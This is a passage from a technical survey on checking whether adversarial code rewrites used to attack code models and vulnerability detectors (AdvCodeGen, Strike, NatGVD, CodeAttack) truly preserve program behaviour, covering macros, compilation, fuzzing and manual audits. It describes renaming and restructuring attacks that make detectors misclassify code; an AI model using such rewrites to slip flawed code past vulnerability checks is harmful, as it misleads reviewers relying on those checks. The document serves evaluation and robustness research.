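Reordering code can change a program's behaviour when a macro contains a jump. Of the 234 kernel macros in the last row of the table, 97 contain a `return`, 83 a `goto`, 42 a `break` and 12 a `continue`. Spinellis shows one from a graphics driver that makes the calling function return `false` if reading a hardware value fails. Swapping a call to such a macro with a neighbouring assignment changes whether the assignment happens before the function returns. A `break` in a macro is equally risky when a rewrite puts the macro call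 inside a new `switch` or loop.

### Moved loop variables and inline assembly

Some traps in C remain even without macros. One is the misplaced loop variable that Hort and colleagues found in a published transformation. The following code has the same form as their case:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

The transformation gives:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
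for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

The new `i` exists only in the first loop, so the second loop uses an undeclared name and the compiler rejects it. If there is a global `i`, the code compiles and the second loop overwrites the global. A search loop followed by `return i;` either does not compile or returns the global's value instead of the position it found. The move is valid only if nothing outside the loop, including macros such as `mtime`, uses the variable.

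Hort and colleagues also tried the variable renaming from RoPGen, a project on identifying the authors of code. They applied it to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions for vulnerability detection, and found that it did not take account of assembly code inside functions. In GCC's notation, such code can look like this:

```c
int add(int a, int b)
{
    __asm__("addl %1, %0" : "+r"(a) : "r"(b));
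    return a;
}
```

In an inline assembly statement, the string holds a processor instruction, and the names in parentheses, such as `a` and `b`, are ordinary uses of variables. A renamer that skips the assembly leaves an old name behind, which usually causes a compile error. The string can also name a global variable. If the renamer changes that global's name but not the string, the error may appear only when the linker combines the compiled files, and a test that compiles the file without linking it would miss the fault.

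The macro `REG(xx)`, found in the packages that Ernst and colleagues studied, combines assembly with string conversion. It declares a variable to be kept in the processor register of the same name. Renaming the variable therefore specifies a different register, or one that does not exist.

Cohen's renaming tool has a machine-checked correctness proof, but the tool does not take preprocessing into account, and the theorem assumes that inline assembly uses neither the old name nor the new one.

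### Objects, overloads and types in C++

C++ adds restrictions that can invalidate a rewrite written for C. Here an attack has inserted an unused variable:

```cpp
int f(int n)
{
    if (n < 0)
        goto fail;
    int unused = 0;   // inserted
    return n;
fail:
    return -1;
}
```

C allows a `goto` to jump past an initialised declaration into the variable's scope, but a C++ compiler rejects it. The same error occurs if the declaration is between two cases of a `switch`. Putting the declaration in its own braces solves the problem, because the variable's scope then ends before the label.

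A C++ variable can do important work even if no later line mentions it. When a program creates an object, C++ runs a function called a constructor, and when the object goes out of scope it runs a destructor. Programmers use this to acquire and release resources:

```cpp
void add(int n)
{
    std::lock_guard<std::mutex> guard(m);
    total += n;
}
```

The constructor of `guard` locks `m`, and the destructor unlocks it at the end of the function. A rewrite that deletes `guard` as an unused variable removes the lock. Wrapping its declaration in separate braces also leaves the addition unprotected, because the destructor then unlocks `m` before the addition begins. Both versions compile and pass any test that uses one thread, but they have a data race with several threads. Inserting an unused object can also change a program's behavior. For example, `std::ofstream log("out.txt");` creates the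 file, or erases its contents if it already exists.

C++ also lets several functions share a name and selects one by the types of the arguments. This is called overload resolution, and it makes changes of type risky:

```cpp
void put(int n)  { std::printf("%d\n", n); }
void put(char c) { std::printf("%c\n", c); }

void show() { char c = 'A'; put(c); }
```

`show()` originally prints `A`. AdvCodeGen replaces `char` with `int8_t`, which is usually another name for `signed char`. C++ treats `char` and `signed char` as different types, so the compiler now selects the version of `put` that takes an `int`, and `show()` silently prints `65`. Renaming a function can have a similar effect. If the new name already belongs to a function with other parameter types, a C compiler would report a conflict, but a C++ compiler accepts the renamed function as an overload, and existing calls may then resolve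 to it.

The replacement of `char` can also repair a bug. On a platform where `char` is unsigned, the following loop never ends:

```c
char c;
while ((c = getchar()) != EOF)
    count++;
```

`EOF` is a negative number, usually −1, which an unsigned `char` cannot hold. With `int8_t c`, the loop stops at the end of the input. Where `char` is signed, the change has no effect here, so an evaluator who tests only on an ordinary PC would approve it.

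### Functions without their files

Most of these faults are easy to recognise once the macros, types and declarations are available. Datasets such as Devign leave them out, so someone checking a rewrite has to manage with something like this:

```c
static int take(Ctx *s, int n)
{
    int ret = 0;
    CHECK(n);
    s->left -= n;
    return ret;
}
```

The function does not compile on its own, because `Ctx` and `CHECK` have no definitions. Suppose an attack renames `ret` to `status`. Here are two definitions that the missing part of the file could contain:

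```c
#define CHECK(x) assert((x) >= 0)
#define CHECK(x) if ((x) < 0) ret = -1
```

With the `assert` definition, the renaming is valid. With the other, it breaks the program. The text of `take` is identical in both cases, so no method that examines only this text can give the right answer for both. Other rewrites of the function depend on missing facts in the same way:

| Rewrite | What has to be true outside the function |
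|---|---|
| Rename `n` | `CHECK` does not turn its argument into a string or paste it |
| Use `size` as the new name | `size` is not a macro, and `CHECK` neither uses nor declares that name |
| Move `s->left -= n` above `CHECK(n)` | `CHECK` neither leaves the function nor uses `s->left` |
| Write `s->left = s->left - n` | in C++, the type of `left` does not give the two forms different effects |

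The correct label may also depend on the macro `CHECK`. If it rejects every `n` greater than `s->left`, the subtraction cannot produce a negative number; otherwise it might.

Supplying an empty definition of `CHECK` would make the function easier to compile, but the answer to the question about `ret` would then be a guess. A stricter policy is to skip any function containing a call that could be a macro. But macro names are capitalized only by convention, and macros like `mtime` look like ordinary variables. In principle, any name that a function uses without declaring could be a macro, so a policy that excluded every function with such a name would leave few to attack.

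Some rewrites make no sense for an isolated function. Hort and colleagues had to leave out transformations that add imports, use the `main` function or need several functions at once. They also attribute some of the faults to the change of dataset, since the original developers had not encountered the edge cases that occur in Devign.

Working with whole projects allows a proper check, which is impossible with `take` alone. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, the researchers manually inspected every changed passage and traced the callers of every modified function. They looked for changes in which code could run and in the values that reached later functions, and for new potential deadlocks in parallel execution.

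Researchers can sometimes recover the missing context, because Devign's functions come from open-source projects. Risse and Böhme, for example, give the exact commit for their FFmpeg function. After retrieving the surrounding files, researchers still have to choose a build configuration to give a macro like `CHECK` a single meaning.

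## Parsing and compilation checks

Once a rewritten function has its headers and a build configuration, the easiest check is to compile it. Compilers work in stages, so a check can catch only the errors detected up to the last stage it reaches.

### What each stage detects

For C, the stages run roughly in this order, with the preprocessor expanding macros between the first two:

| Stage | What the tools do | Faults they detect |
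|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | split the text into names, numbers, strings and symbols | the string `"p = %d\p"`, which text replacement left with an invalid escape code (an error in Java, usually only a warning in C) |
| Parsing | arrange the tokens into declarations, statements and expressions | a parameter called `return`; the line `int 1 = 0;` |
| Name resolution and type checking | link each name to a declaration and compare types | a second loop whose `i` has lost its declaration; two variables of the same name in one scope; a call to `printf` after a parameter has taken that name |
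| Compiling to machine code | translate the program and assemble the instructions | an instruction in an assembly string that text replacement has garbled |
| Linking | combine the compiled files | a function that one file has renamed and another still calls by its old name |

Many of the faults described so far pass all five stages. For example, C allows the captured parameter in `return y + y;`, the `while` loop that skips its `i++` after `continue`, and the `return 0;` that an insertion has cut off from its `if`.

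Whether a compiler detects a wrong reference is partly luck, as the misplaced loop variable showed. If a structure captures a reference to a number, the compiler will usually report an error, but if one `int` captures a reference to another, there is no type mismatch to report. Warnings can catch some of these cases. GCC's optional `-Wshadow` warning would flag Cohen's faulty renaming, though it would also flag the harmless one.

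Python offers much less protection, and all three faulty versions of `clip` compile.

### Parsing with Tree-sitter

Researchers who lack the headers often check only that a rewrite parses. A popular tool for this is Tree-sitter, a library that builds a syntax tree from source code. According to Tree-sitter's *Introduction*, its developers want it to be fast enough to run on every keystroke in a text editor and to give useful results even when the code contains syntax errors, as a half-typed line nearly always does. Tree-sitter therefore returns a tree for almost any text and marks the places that don't fit the grammar, so a script that checks only whether it got a tree back will accept broken code.

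Tree-sitter also keeps no record of types or declarations. In C, `size * p;` declares a pointer if `size` is a type and multiplies two numbers if `size` is a variable. A compiler looks up the declaration of `size` to determine which applies, whereas Tree-sitter must choose one parse without that information.

Sun and colleagues use Tree-sitter on 5,000 C and C++ functions. Many of these produce error markers before any attack, because they contain unknown macros, so the check compares counts. With E(x) for the number of error markers in the tree of x, a rewrite x′ passes if

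E(x′) ≤ E(x)

Comparing the number of errors before and after a transformation filters out errors that were already there, but it can miss new ones, since a rewrite that removes one error and introduces another still passes.

The same attack shows how much weaker a check parsing is than compiling. Sun and colleagues renamed one identifier in each function, and between 98.0% and 98.6% of the renamings passed the Tree-sitter check, depending on the model under attack. They then repeated the renaming on 1,434 functions that had compiled on their own with six standard headers added, and only 1,303 (90.9%) still compiled.

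The paper attributes the 131 failures to collisions with names from the headers, such as `size_t` and `printf`. But the attack used the same new name everywhere, so it could not have collided with several header names. More likely, the tool sometimes chose a header name as the identifier to replace. If it renames the type `size_t` to `x_1`, the line `size_t len = 0;` becomes `x_1 len = 0;`. This parses because `x_1` could be a type, but it doesn't compile because no such type is defined. The renamings in the main experiments had all passed the paper's rules, which included a check for conflicts with existing variables.

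This compilation check used GCC's `-fsyntax-only` option, which checks names and types as well as syntax but doesn't generate machine code or link the program. Another option suppressed diagnostics about calls to undeclared functions. If a renamer wrongly changed a call from `count()` to `count1()`, the check could therefore accept the result, and the mistake would appear only during linking.

### CodeAttack and the human reader

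Some early attacks did not require their rewrites to compile. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) replaced influential tokens with substitutes suggested by CodeBERT and allowed a substitute to have one operator too many or too few, like a typing error. The data consisted of snippets that could not compile, so three people judged the syntax of 60 randomly chosen rewrites. On average, they found 70% of the rewrites in C#, 60% in Java and 76.19% in Python syntactically correct. Two competing attacks designed for English text scored lower.

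Here too, correct syntax is a weaker requirement than compiling. One of the paper's examples changes a C# parameter from `byte b` to `bytes b`. The grammar allows this, but C# has no built-in `bytes` type, so the method does not compile unless the project defines one. The share of rewrites that would compile is therefore probably lower than these figures.

Jha and Reddy reply that an attack should be judged by whether a person can still follow the code. They distinguish a formal channel of code, which compilers and interpreters use, from a natural channel of names and comments, which people use to understand it. In their view, code models work mainly in the natural channel. In a separate test, readers rated the rewritten code 4.14 out of 5 on average for understandability.

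Adversarial rewrites don't need to compile when the aim is to measure robustness to coding errors, as CodeAttack does. Programmers often ask for help with unfinished code. A person would see at once what a typing error like `bytes b` was meant to be, and a tool that can describe a method sensibly should not produce nonsense because of one such error.

Testing a model on broken code does not measure whether it treats equivalent programs alike. The correct answer is also less clear. *CodeAttack* includes translation from C# to Java, and a translator given `bytes b` might reasonably keep the unknown type or correct it to `byte`. The scoring favours the correction because it compares the output with the reference translation of the original method. Jha and Reddy acknowledge that a model could avoid their attack by compiling or running the code first.

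### Compiling functions without their headers

*NatGVD*, which attacks vulnerability detectors by rewriting conditions, loops and assignments, reports a much better result. Every file it generated from the Devign dataset compiled with Clang, a C and C++ compiler.

The paper does not explain how the developers supplied the headers, types and macros that Devign leaves out, or which Clang options they used. It describes its samples as generally isolated functions with unclear type dependencies. The developers may have retrieved the original files, written substitute declarations, or counted a file as compilable if Clang could build a syntax tree for it. These checks would differ greatly in strength. Retrieving the original files would test a rewrite against its real declarations, while substitute declarations can hide a collision with a real macro.

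The perfect score also covers only functions that Clang could first parse into a valid tree, because *NatGVD* does not rewrite any others. Clang could parse 81% to 85% of the vulnerable functions that the target models had correctly detected. The paper gives no compilation result for Big-Vul, its second dataset.

In their tests on the Juliet suite, Duan and colleagues avoid missing headers by putting each rewritten function back into its complete source file, which they can do because Juliet comes with whole programs. Their success rates exclude any case that they cannot compile.

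### Where the 67.2% figure comes from

Yasuhara and Hayashi justify their compilation check by citing a statistic that 67.2% of bugs in refactoring engines, the parts of programming tools that restructure code automatically, show up as compilation errors or crashes. They add that compiling is only a necessary condition for preserving behaviour.

The figure comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs*, who classified 518 bugs in Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans by their symptoms:

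| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The new program does not compile | 242 | 46.7% |
| The refactoring engine crashes | 106 | 20.5% |
| The new program compiles but behaves differently | 66 | 12.7% |
| Other, such as misleading warnings or lost comments | 104 | 20.1% |

The first two rows add up to 348 bugs, or 67.2%. "Crash" here means that the engine stopped, so there may be no new program to compile. A compiler would therefore detect fewer than half of the 518 bugs. Most of the bugs in the other rows, which make up 32.8% of the total, leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Of the 308 bugs that produced a broken program, 79% caused a compilation error.

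That 21% probably underestimates silent faults, because Wang and colleagues studied bugs that users had reported and developers had fixed. A user sees a compilation error immediately but may never notice that a program now computes something else. *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2013) applied 29 refactorings to automatically generated Java programs, tested the results, and identified 57 bugs that caused compilation errors and 63 that changed behaviour.

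These counts describe bugs, and a single bug can break one rewrite or thousands. They also come from Java, where the compiler checks types, and many of the same mistakes would compile in Python.

### Programs that compile and behave differently

In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) drew on Wang and colleagues' collection to rebuild 226 bugs as small Java programs. The standard Java compiler rejected 185 of the refactored programs. For each of the 41 it accepted, they wrote a test that passed on the original program and failed on the refactored one.

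The original programs average only 10.8 lines, so silent changes do not require complicated code. In one of them, `x` is an empty array and `c` is false:

```java
if (c)
    System.out.println(x[0]);
else
    System.out.println("ok");
```

The original program prints "ok". IntelliJ IDEA moved the whole statement into a new method and replaced it with the call `g(c, x[0])`. Java evaluates a method's arguments before calling it, so the new program reads `x[0]` even though `c` is false, and it throws an exception. The types all match, and the compiler reports nothing. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

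Yasuhara and Hayashi provide a direct comparison between compiling and testing. For one project, commons-cli, they ran the test suite after each of 584 moves of statements between methods:

| Outcome | Moves |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 27 |
| Compiled but failed a test | 175 |
| Compiled and passed all tests | 382 |

Compilation detected 27 of the 202 failures, or about 13%. In 168 of the 175 silent failures, the move had changed the order of side effects, for example by swapping two calls that add elements to the same list. The tool is designed to leave that order for the developer to check, so another tool might do much better, and results from one project are weak evidence about others. Still, an attack that reorders statements without checking side effects would run the same risk, which compiling the results would barely reduce.

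A program can still compile after an edit changes its behaviour. GIN is a toolkit for improving programs automatically by copying, deleting, replacing or swapping lines and statements at random. *Dissecting Copy/Delete/Replace/Swap mutations* (Licorish and Wagner, 2022) examined 58 edits that GIN made to Java snippets from Stack Overflow. All 58 edited snippets compiled and no longer triggered any performance warnings from PMD, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses. After reading them by hand, Licorish and Wagner judged that 2 edits kept the program's meaning, 6 mostly kept it and 50 changed it.

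If behaviour includes output, the six intermediate cases also changed behaviour. For example, one edit deleted the statement that put a dash between the letters of a word. The two edits that preserved behaviour produced the same code, in which an assignment to an array element appears twice in a row.

The sample exaggerates how often a compiling edit is wrong. Licorish and Wagner selected these edits because they removed a warning. Deleting the code that caused the warning is an easy way to do that, and 36 of the 58 edits did this. GIN can also use tests to reject bad edits, but the snippets had no tests.

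## Test suites and differential fuzzing

Running both versions of a program can expose faults that a compiler accepts, but only on the inputs that somebody tries.

### What a passed test shows

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and checks an assertion about the result, so a rewrite that passes may still differ on other inputs or in ways that the assertion ignores. The AdvCodeGen rule that turns an `if` into a `switch` provides an example:

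```c
int before(int n) { if (n) return 10; else return 20; }

int after(int n)
{
    switch (n) { case 1: return 10; default: return 20; }
}
```

Suppose the tests call the function with 0 and 1. They execute every line and both branches of each version, and both versions return the same results. With 2, however, the original returns 10 and the rewrite returns 20. A test suite can therefore be inadequate even if it has high coverage (the share of lines or branches that the tests execute). Low coverage does show that a suite is inadequate.

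*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured how much the tests of well-known projects miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents try to fix 500 real bugs in Python projects. A language model wrote new tests for relevant lines that the existing tests did not reach. It also wrote plausible but wrong fixes, and then tests to reject them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%).

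One of these bugs was in Django, a web framework. The correct fix converts a database password to a string before handing it to another program. The original test executed the faulty line, but only with a password that was already a string, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

The 19.78% figure does not estimate how many faulty rewrites would pass, because it concerns bug fixes, which have to change a program's behaviour, while rewrites must preserve it. Rewrites are easier to check in one respect, because the original program's output is the correct result for any input.

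### Tests that do not reach the rewrite

Sometimes the tests never run the code in its rewritten form. De Koning (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, renamed Java functions and variables, among other changes, before asking language models to repair bugs. Because a renamed function no longer matches the calls to it elsewhere in the project, De Koning restored the old function name before running the project's tests. This is a sensible way to score repairs, but passing the tests then doesn't show that the function renaming was valid.

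Refactorings pose a similar problem, because existing or generated tests often fail to compile or run on both the original and refactored versions (*SemaDiff*, 2026). *SemaDiff* gets around this by generating tests for code that depends on the refactored part. It could determine whether a refactoring preserved behaviour in about 76% of cases, with 100% precision.

Mahmud and colleagues avoid the problem because they rewrite whole Python repositories, callers included, and leave the test files alone. They applied each of their 14 rewrite rules separately, at every applicable site, in three projects:

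| Project | What it does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 12,994 |
| sqlfluff | checks database queries for style and errors | 10,060 |
| xarray | handles labelled arrays | 19,917 |

Under each of the 14 rules, every test had the same outcome as on the unmodified project. Each rule ran alone, so any failure could have been traced to the rule that caused it. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but Mahmud and colleagues say that it is limited by the coverage of the test suites and is not a proof.

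Mahmud and colleagues combine three rules at a time in their experiments with coding agents, and one rewrite can create new places for another to apply. If every rule preserved the behaviour of every program, any sequence of rules would too, but tests on three unmodified projects support that premise only for the kinds of code in those projects. As a further check, the researchers ran each task's tests on every variant before using it.

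### AdvCodeGen's substitute programs

Jung and colleagues could not test the programs that AdvCodeGen attacked, because BigVul and Devign have no unit tests. They used HumanEval-X instead, a set of short programming problems with solutions and tests in five languages. Of its 164 C++ solutions, 160 compiled and passed their tests before any rewriting. Jung and colleagues then applied one to four rewrites in sequence:

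| Rewrites applied | Compiled (of 160) | Passed tests (of 160) | Compiled but failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 | 10 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 | 7 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 | 4 |

In the table, 601 of 640 results passed the tests over the four stages, an average of 93.9%. Jung and colleagues give the average as 91.88%, which is the figure for two rewrites alone (147 of 160) and slightly understates AdvCodeGen's overall pass rate. Their compilation average, 97.19%, is correct.

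Of the 39 failures, 18 were compilation errors and 21 appeared only when the tests ran. AdvCodeGen neither compiled nor tested candidates during the attack. It used Tree-sitter to discard those that did not parse, then submitted the rest to the vulnerability detector. A program that compiles nearly always parses, so this filter would have let through at least the 21 that compiled.

The number of passing programs rose from 145 to 149 with the fourth rewrite. Jung and colleagues suggest that some rewrites compensate for each other when combined. The language model that carries out the rewrites might also repair an earlier mistake, since its instructions require all tests to keep passing.

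These results are weak evidence about the attacked programs because HumanEval-X solutions are short and self-contained, unlike the functions in BigVul and Devign. The 160 programs were also not used in an attack, so no search could have favoured broken rewrites.

### How differential fuzzing works

Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and compares the results to check whether the versions are equivalent on those inputs. Nobody has to write assertions, because each version's results serve as the expected results for the other.

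How much agreement is worth depends on how often a faulty rewrite would differ. If the versions disagree on a fraction p of possible inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A rewrite that differs from the original program on 0.3% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. For the faulty `switch` above, almost any random integer reveals the error. The rule that scales a comparison by 2.0 and 0.5 is much harder to catch. In the earlier example, `len + 8 > size`, the sum wraps around for very large values of `len`, but the scaled version does not. With `size` at 64, the two versions disagree on only 8 of about 4.3 billion possible values of `len`, so the chance that 2,000 random values include one of them is about 1 in 270,000.

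Many fuzzers improve on random choice by keeping inputs that reach new branches and altering them. That does not help with this comparison, because ordinary values easily reach both of its outcomes. Testing the largest and smallest integers would find the difference quickly.

### Refactorings that pass their tests but change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used differential fuzzing to measure how many faulty rewrites pass existing tests. They gave 364 Python programs from three programming benchmarks to six language models, using one prompt to request a faster version and another to request a simpler one. In both prompts, they told the model to return the code unchanged if it could not improve it safely.

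This produced 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer removed those that failed to compile or timed out, leaving 3,538. They ran each refactored function on 2,000 generated inputs and each refactored whole program on 1,000. The inputs had to satisfy constraints that GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked, such as the type of each argument.

The share of refactorings that were not equivalent to the original ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was about 26% for both simplification and optimisation.

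Dristi and Dwyer then ran the benchmarks' own tests on the 933 refactorings that fuzzing had exposed, and 202 of them (21.65%) passed. The last column below is a further calculation from their counts:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed tests | Wrong, as a share of all that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
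| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

The calculation assumes that every refactoring that fuzzing found equivalent also passes its tests. On that assumption, 2,605 equivalent refactorings and 202 faulty ones passed, and

202 / (2,605 + 202) ≈ 7.2%

About 7% of the refactorings that passed the tests were still wrong. The true share is probably higher, because fuzzing also misses some differences, and because any supposedly equivalent refactorings that failed their tests would have to be excluded from the denominator.

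APPS has by far the most tests per problem, yet its tests missed about the same share of faulty refactorings as those of the other datasets. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of its tests may exercise the same paths through the program. On APPS, 9.6% of the refactorings that passed were wrong, a higher share than on the other datasets, because the models broke more of its programs. The reliability of a pass therefore depends partly on what produced the rewrite. A carefully restricted renaming tool produces few broken programs for the tests to miss, while a language model that restructures code freely may produce many.

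The HumanEval result gives a rough idea of how many broken programs AdvCodeGen's check could have missed, since HumanEval-X is based on the same 164 problems. After four rewrites, 11 of the 160 programs failed. If the C++ tests also miss 21% of faulty programs, about three of the 149 that passed were broken too. This is only an illustration, because the languages, the models and the rewrites all differ.

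*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against applying Dristi and Dwyer's percentages to every refactoring that the models generated. Dristi and Dwyer had removed 830 of the 4,368 refactorings (19%). The overall share of faulty refactorings would be 21% if all 830 were equivalent to the originals and 40% if all were faulty. Code that does not compile is certainly invalid, but code that times out may just be slow.

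These were ordinary refactorings, not attacks, and the six models are well behind those of late 2026. *CodeTaste* (2026) tested somewhat newer models by giving coding agents detailed instructions for large refactorings. The test pass rate was 76.0% for GPT-5.2 and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tasks were much larger than a HumanEval function and were checked with tests instead of fuzzing, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show whether models have become more or less reliable. The *CodeTaste* results do show that capable models were still breaking tests on demanding refactorings in early 2026.

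### What fuzzing misses

Writing an input generator by hand for every program takes a lot of work. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) introduces a tool that has a language model write the generator. A generator for binary search, for example, has to produce sorted lists and should choose some search values that are in the list and some that are not. The tool tries each generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends any errors back to the model for repair, giving up after three failed attempts. It then fuzzes both programs until it has tried 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds have passed.

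Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python or Java programs, using the benchmarks' tests to decide which pairs behaved differently. Half of the pairs consisted of a program and a copy with one small edit, and the tool detected every copy that behaved differently. In the other half, a person or a language model had written the second program separately. The tool detected 92% of the pairs that differed in this half and missed the rest, even though its inputs reached on average 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and 99% in the Java ones. Language models asked to judge the same pairs detected between 51% and 82%.

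DIFUZZI compares only return values or printed output, so it would accept a rewrite that changes a global variable or writes an extra file. Dristi and Dwyer plan to add such effects to the comparison. DIFUZZI also treats two failures as agreement, so it would accept a rewrite that throws a different exception from the original.

The choice of inputs is a more serious problem for vulnerability detection. DIFUZZI accepts a generator only if the original program finishes normally on the trial inputs, and in the evaluation just 8 of about 459,000 inputs made an original fail. This is sensible for refactoring, where it doesn't matter what a binary search does with an unsorted list. But a vulnerability often appears only on inputs the programmer did not expect. A C fuzzer built on the same principle could accept a rewrite that repairs an out-of-bounds write by adding a range check. The fuzzer would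 also need inputs known to trigger the flaw, which is why *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* replays an exploit after each rewrite.

### Aiming tests at the changed code

An evaluator knows which lines a rewrite has changed and can focus tests on them. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) does this for pull requests. If a change affects an internal function, the tool traces its callers back to a function that outside code can call. It gives this information to a language model and asks for tests, then tells the model which changed lines the tests missed and asks for more.

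The tool compares the two versions as follows:

- If only one version fails with an error, they differ.
- If both fail, they differ when the types of error differ.
- If neither fails, they differ when the outputs differ.

This comparison would catch the changed exception that DIFUZZI accepts. Hu and colleagues remove incidental details such as timestamps from the output. They also run every test again on both versions and discard any test whose result changes between runs. Otherwise, a program that prints the time would appear to differ from an identical copy.

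The tests exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests and covered 90.7% of the changed code on average. Some of the remaining 21.8% may have left behaviour unchanged, so they are not necessarily failures of the tool. The method suits adversarial rewrites of complete projects, but it cannot help with isolated functions that cannot be run.

### Strike's execution check

Duan and colleagues went further than Jung and colleagues by running the programs that they had actually attacked, at least for vulnerability detection. They describe the data as coming from Juliet, a suite of C test programs with known flaws. The check works as follows:

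1. Use the recorded file path and function name to find the complete source file that the function came from.
2. Replace that function with the version produced by Strike, and leave the other files, the inputs and the build settings unchanged.
3. Compile both versions with the same compiler and sanitizer.
4. Run each original test case three times, and keep it only if it gives the same observable verdict every time.
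5. Run the rewritten version and compare its verdict with the original's: the same category of sanitizer report or crash for a vulnerable program, and a clean finish with the same output for a benign one.

The repeated runs matter because a memory error can crash the original on one run but not the next, so a single comparison could pass or fail the rewrite by chance. Matching categories is still a fairly coarse test. A rewrite that removed one buffer overflow and introduced another could be put in the same category as the original.

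Duan and colleagues attacked three models, and tried to check every function that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Validation coverage is the share of these functions for which the check produced a verdict. The last column is a further calculation, and shows how low the preservation rate would be if every excluded rewrite had changed the program's behaviour:

| Model | Functions | Checked | Validation coverage | Verdict preserved, of those checked | Lowest possible rate for all functions |
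|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,742 | 1,538 | 88.29% | 98.61% | 87.1% |
| CodeGPT | 1,782 | 1,571 | 88.16% | 98.78% | 87.1% |
| CodeT5 | 1,738 | 1,526 | 87.80% | 98.39% | 86.4% |

Among the functions that Duan and colleagues could check, only 1.2% to 1.6% of the rewrites changed the verdict. This result is much better than AdvCodeGen's, and it was measured on the attacked functions themselves rather than on substitutes. But it excludes about 12% of the functions, which they acknowledge may bias it.

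### The missing 12 percent

A function drops out of the check if the researchers cannot find its source file, compile it, run it or get a reliable verdict. A missing file is a problem with the dataset and probably has little to do with the rewrite. An erratic verdict on the original function also predates the attack, but a rewrite may disturb erratic flaws especially easily.

If the original file compiles and the rewritten one does not, the rewrite is invalid, but excluding it keeps it from lowering the preservation rate. Duan and colleagues report one coverage figure for all reasons for exclusion combined, so it is unclear how many of the excluded rewrites were broken. The true preservation rate is between about 87% and 99%. Compiling every original first and counting each new compilation error as a failure would narrow that range with little extra work.

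The data are also puzzling. Duan and colleagues report 21,854 functions for training, 2,732 for validation and 2,732 for testing, which add up to 27,318, exactly the size Hort and colleagues give for Devign. The CodeBERT detector's accuracy, 63.76%, is also exactly what Yang and colleagues reported for CodeBERT on C functions from two open-source projects.

A copying error in the description of the dataset would not fully explain this, because the same numbers reappear in the execution check. CodeBERT classified 1,742 functions correctly, which is 63.76% of 2,732. Duan and colleagues may have drawn a sample from Juliet of the same size as Devign, but that would not explain the matching accuracy. If the functions came from Devign instead, they would have no Juliet source files to go back into, and the check could not have worked as described. The code has been released, so other researchers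 may be able to settle the question. Until they do, the preservation rate of 98.4% to 98.8% is less certain than the careful procedure suggests.

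## Manual inspection, static checks and proofs

Many rewritten functions cannot run because their files are missing, and a run only shows what happens on the inputs tried. The remaining checks compare the original and rewritten versions without running them. A person, a set of rules or a language model can look for differences in behavior, and for some rewrites a tool can prove that there are none.

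### An audit of 39 published transformations

Hort and colleagues wanted to improve defect detectors by combining a model's predictions for several equivalent versions of a function. They needed transformations they could trust, so they collected published ones and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Publications that apply semantics-preserving transformations | 28, with 94 different transformations |
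| Publications that share their code | 19 |
| Of these, publications whose code handles C or C++ and implements several transformations | 4 |
| Transformations from those four that work on single functions in Devign | 39 |
| Transformations that passed a manual check | 16 |

The four projects were NatGen, which trains code models on rewritten programs; CodeImitator and RoPGen, which deal with disguising or recognising a programmer's style; and Risse and Böhme's work on vulnerability detection. Hort and colleagues applied each transformation to functions from Devign and read up to 20 of the results, rejecting the transformation as soon as they found a mistake. They rejected 23 of the 39 transformations, and none of the 16 they kept came from NatGen.

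It would be easy to misread this as a finding that 59% of rewritten programs were wrong. The figure is the share of transformations with at least one known failure. If a transformation breaks a fraction p of functions, the chance that 20 randomly chosen results include a broken one is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

For p = 5%, this is 64%. If each of the 39 transformations broke 4.4% of functions, the audit would reject about 23 of them on average. The true share of broken programs could also be much higher, because the readers stopped at the first mistake.

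By the same formula, a transformation that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of producing 20 correct results and passing the check. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might expose further faults.

Some of the failures, such as the undeclared loop variable and the skipped assembly code, may have come from reusing code on new data, so the audit doesn't prove that 23 transformations were wrong in the studies that introduced them. But anyone who reuses a "semantics-preserving" transformation has to check it again. Hort and colleagues suggest that researchers build a shared framework of transformations, with proofs that they are correct.

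### What 100 correct files can rule out

The manual check of *NatGVD* went much better. Two of its developers, each with at least five years' experience in software development, compared 100 randomly selected rewritten files with their originals and judged all of them equivalent. The files covered every type of rewrite.

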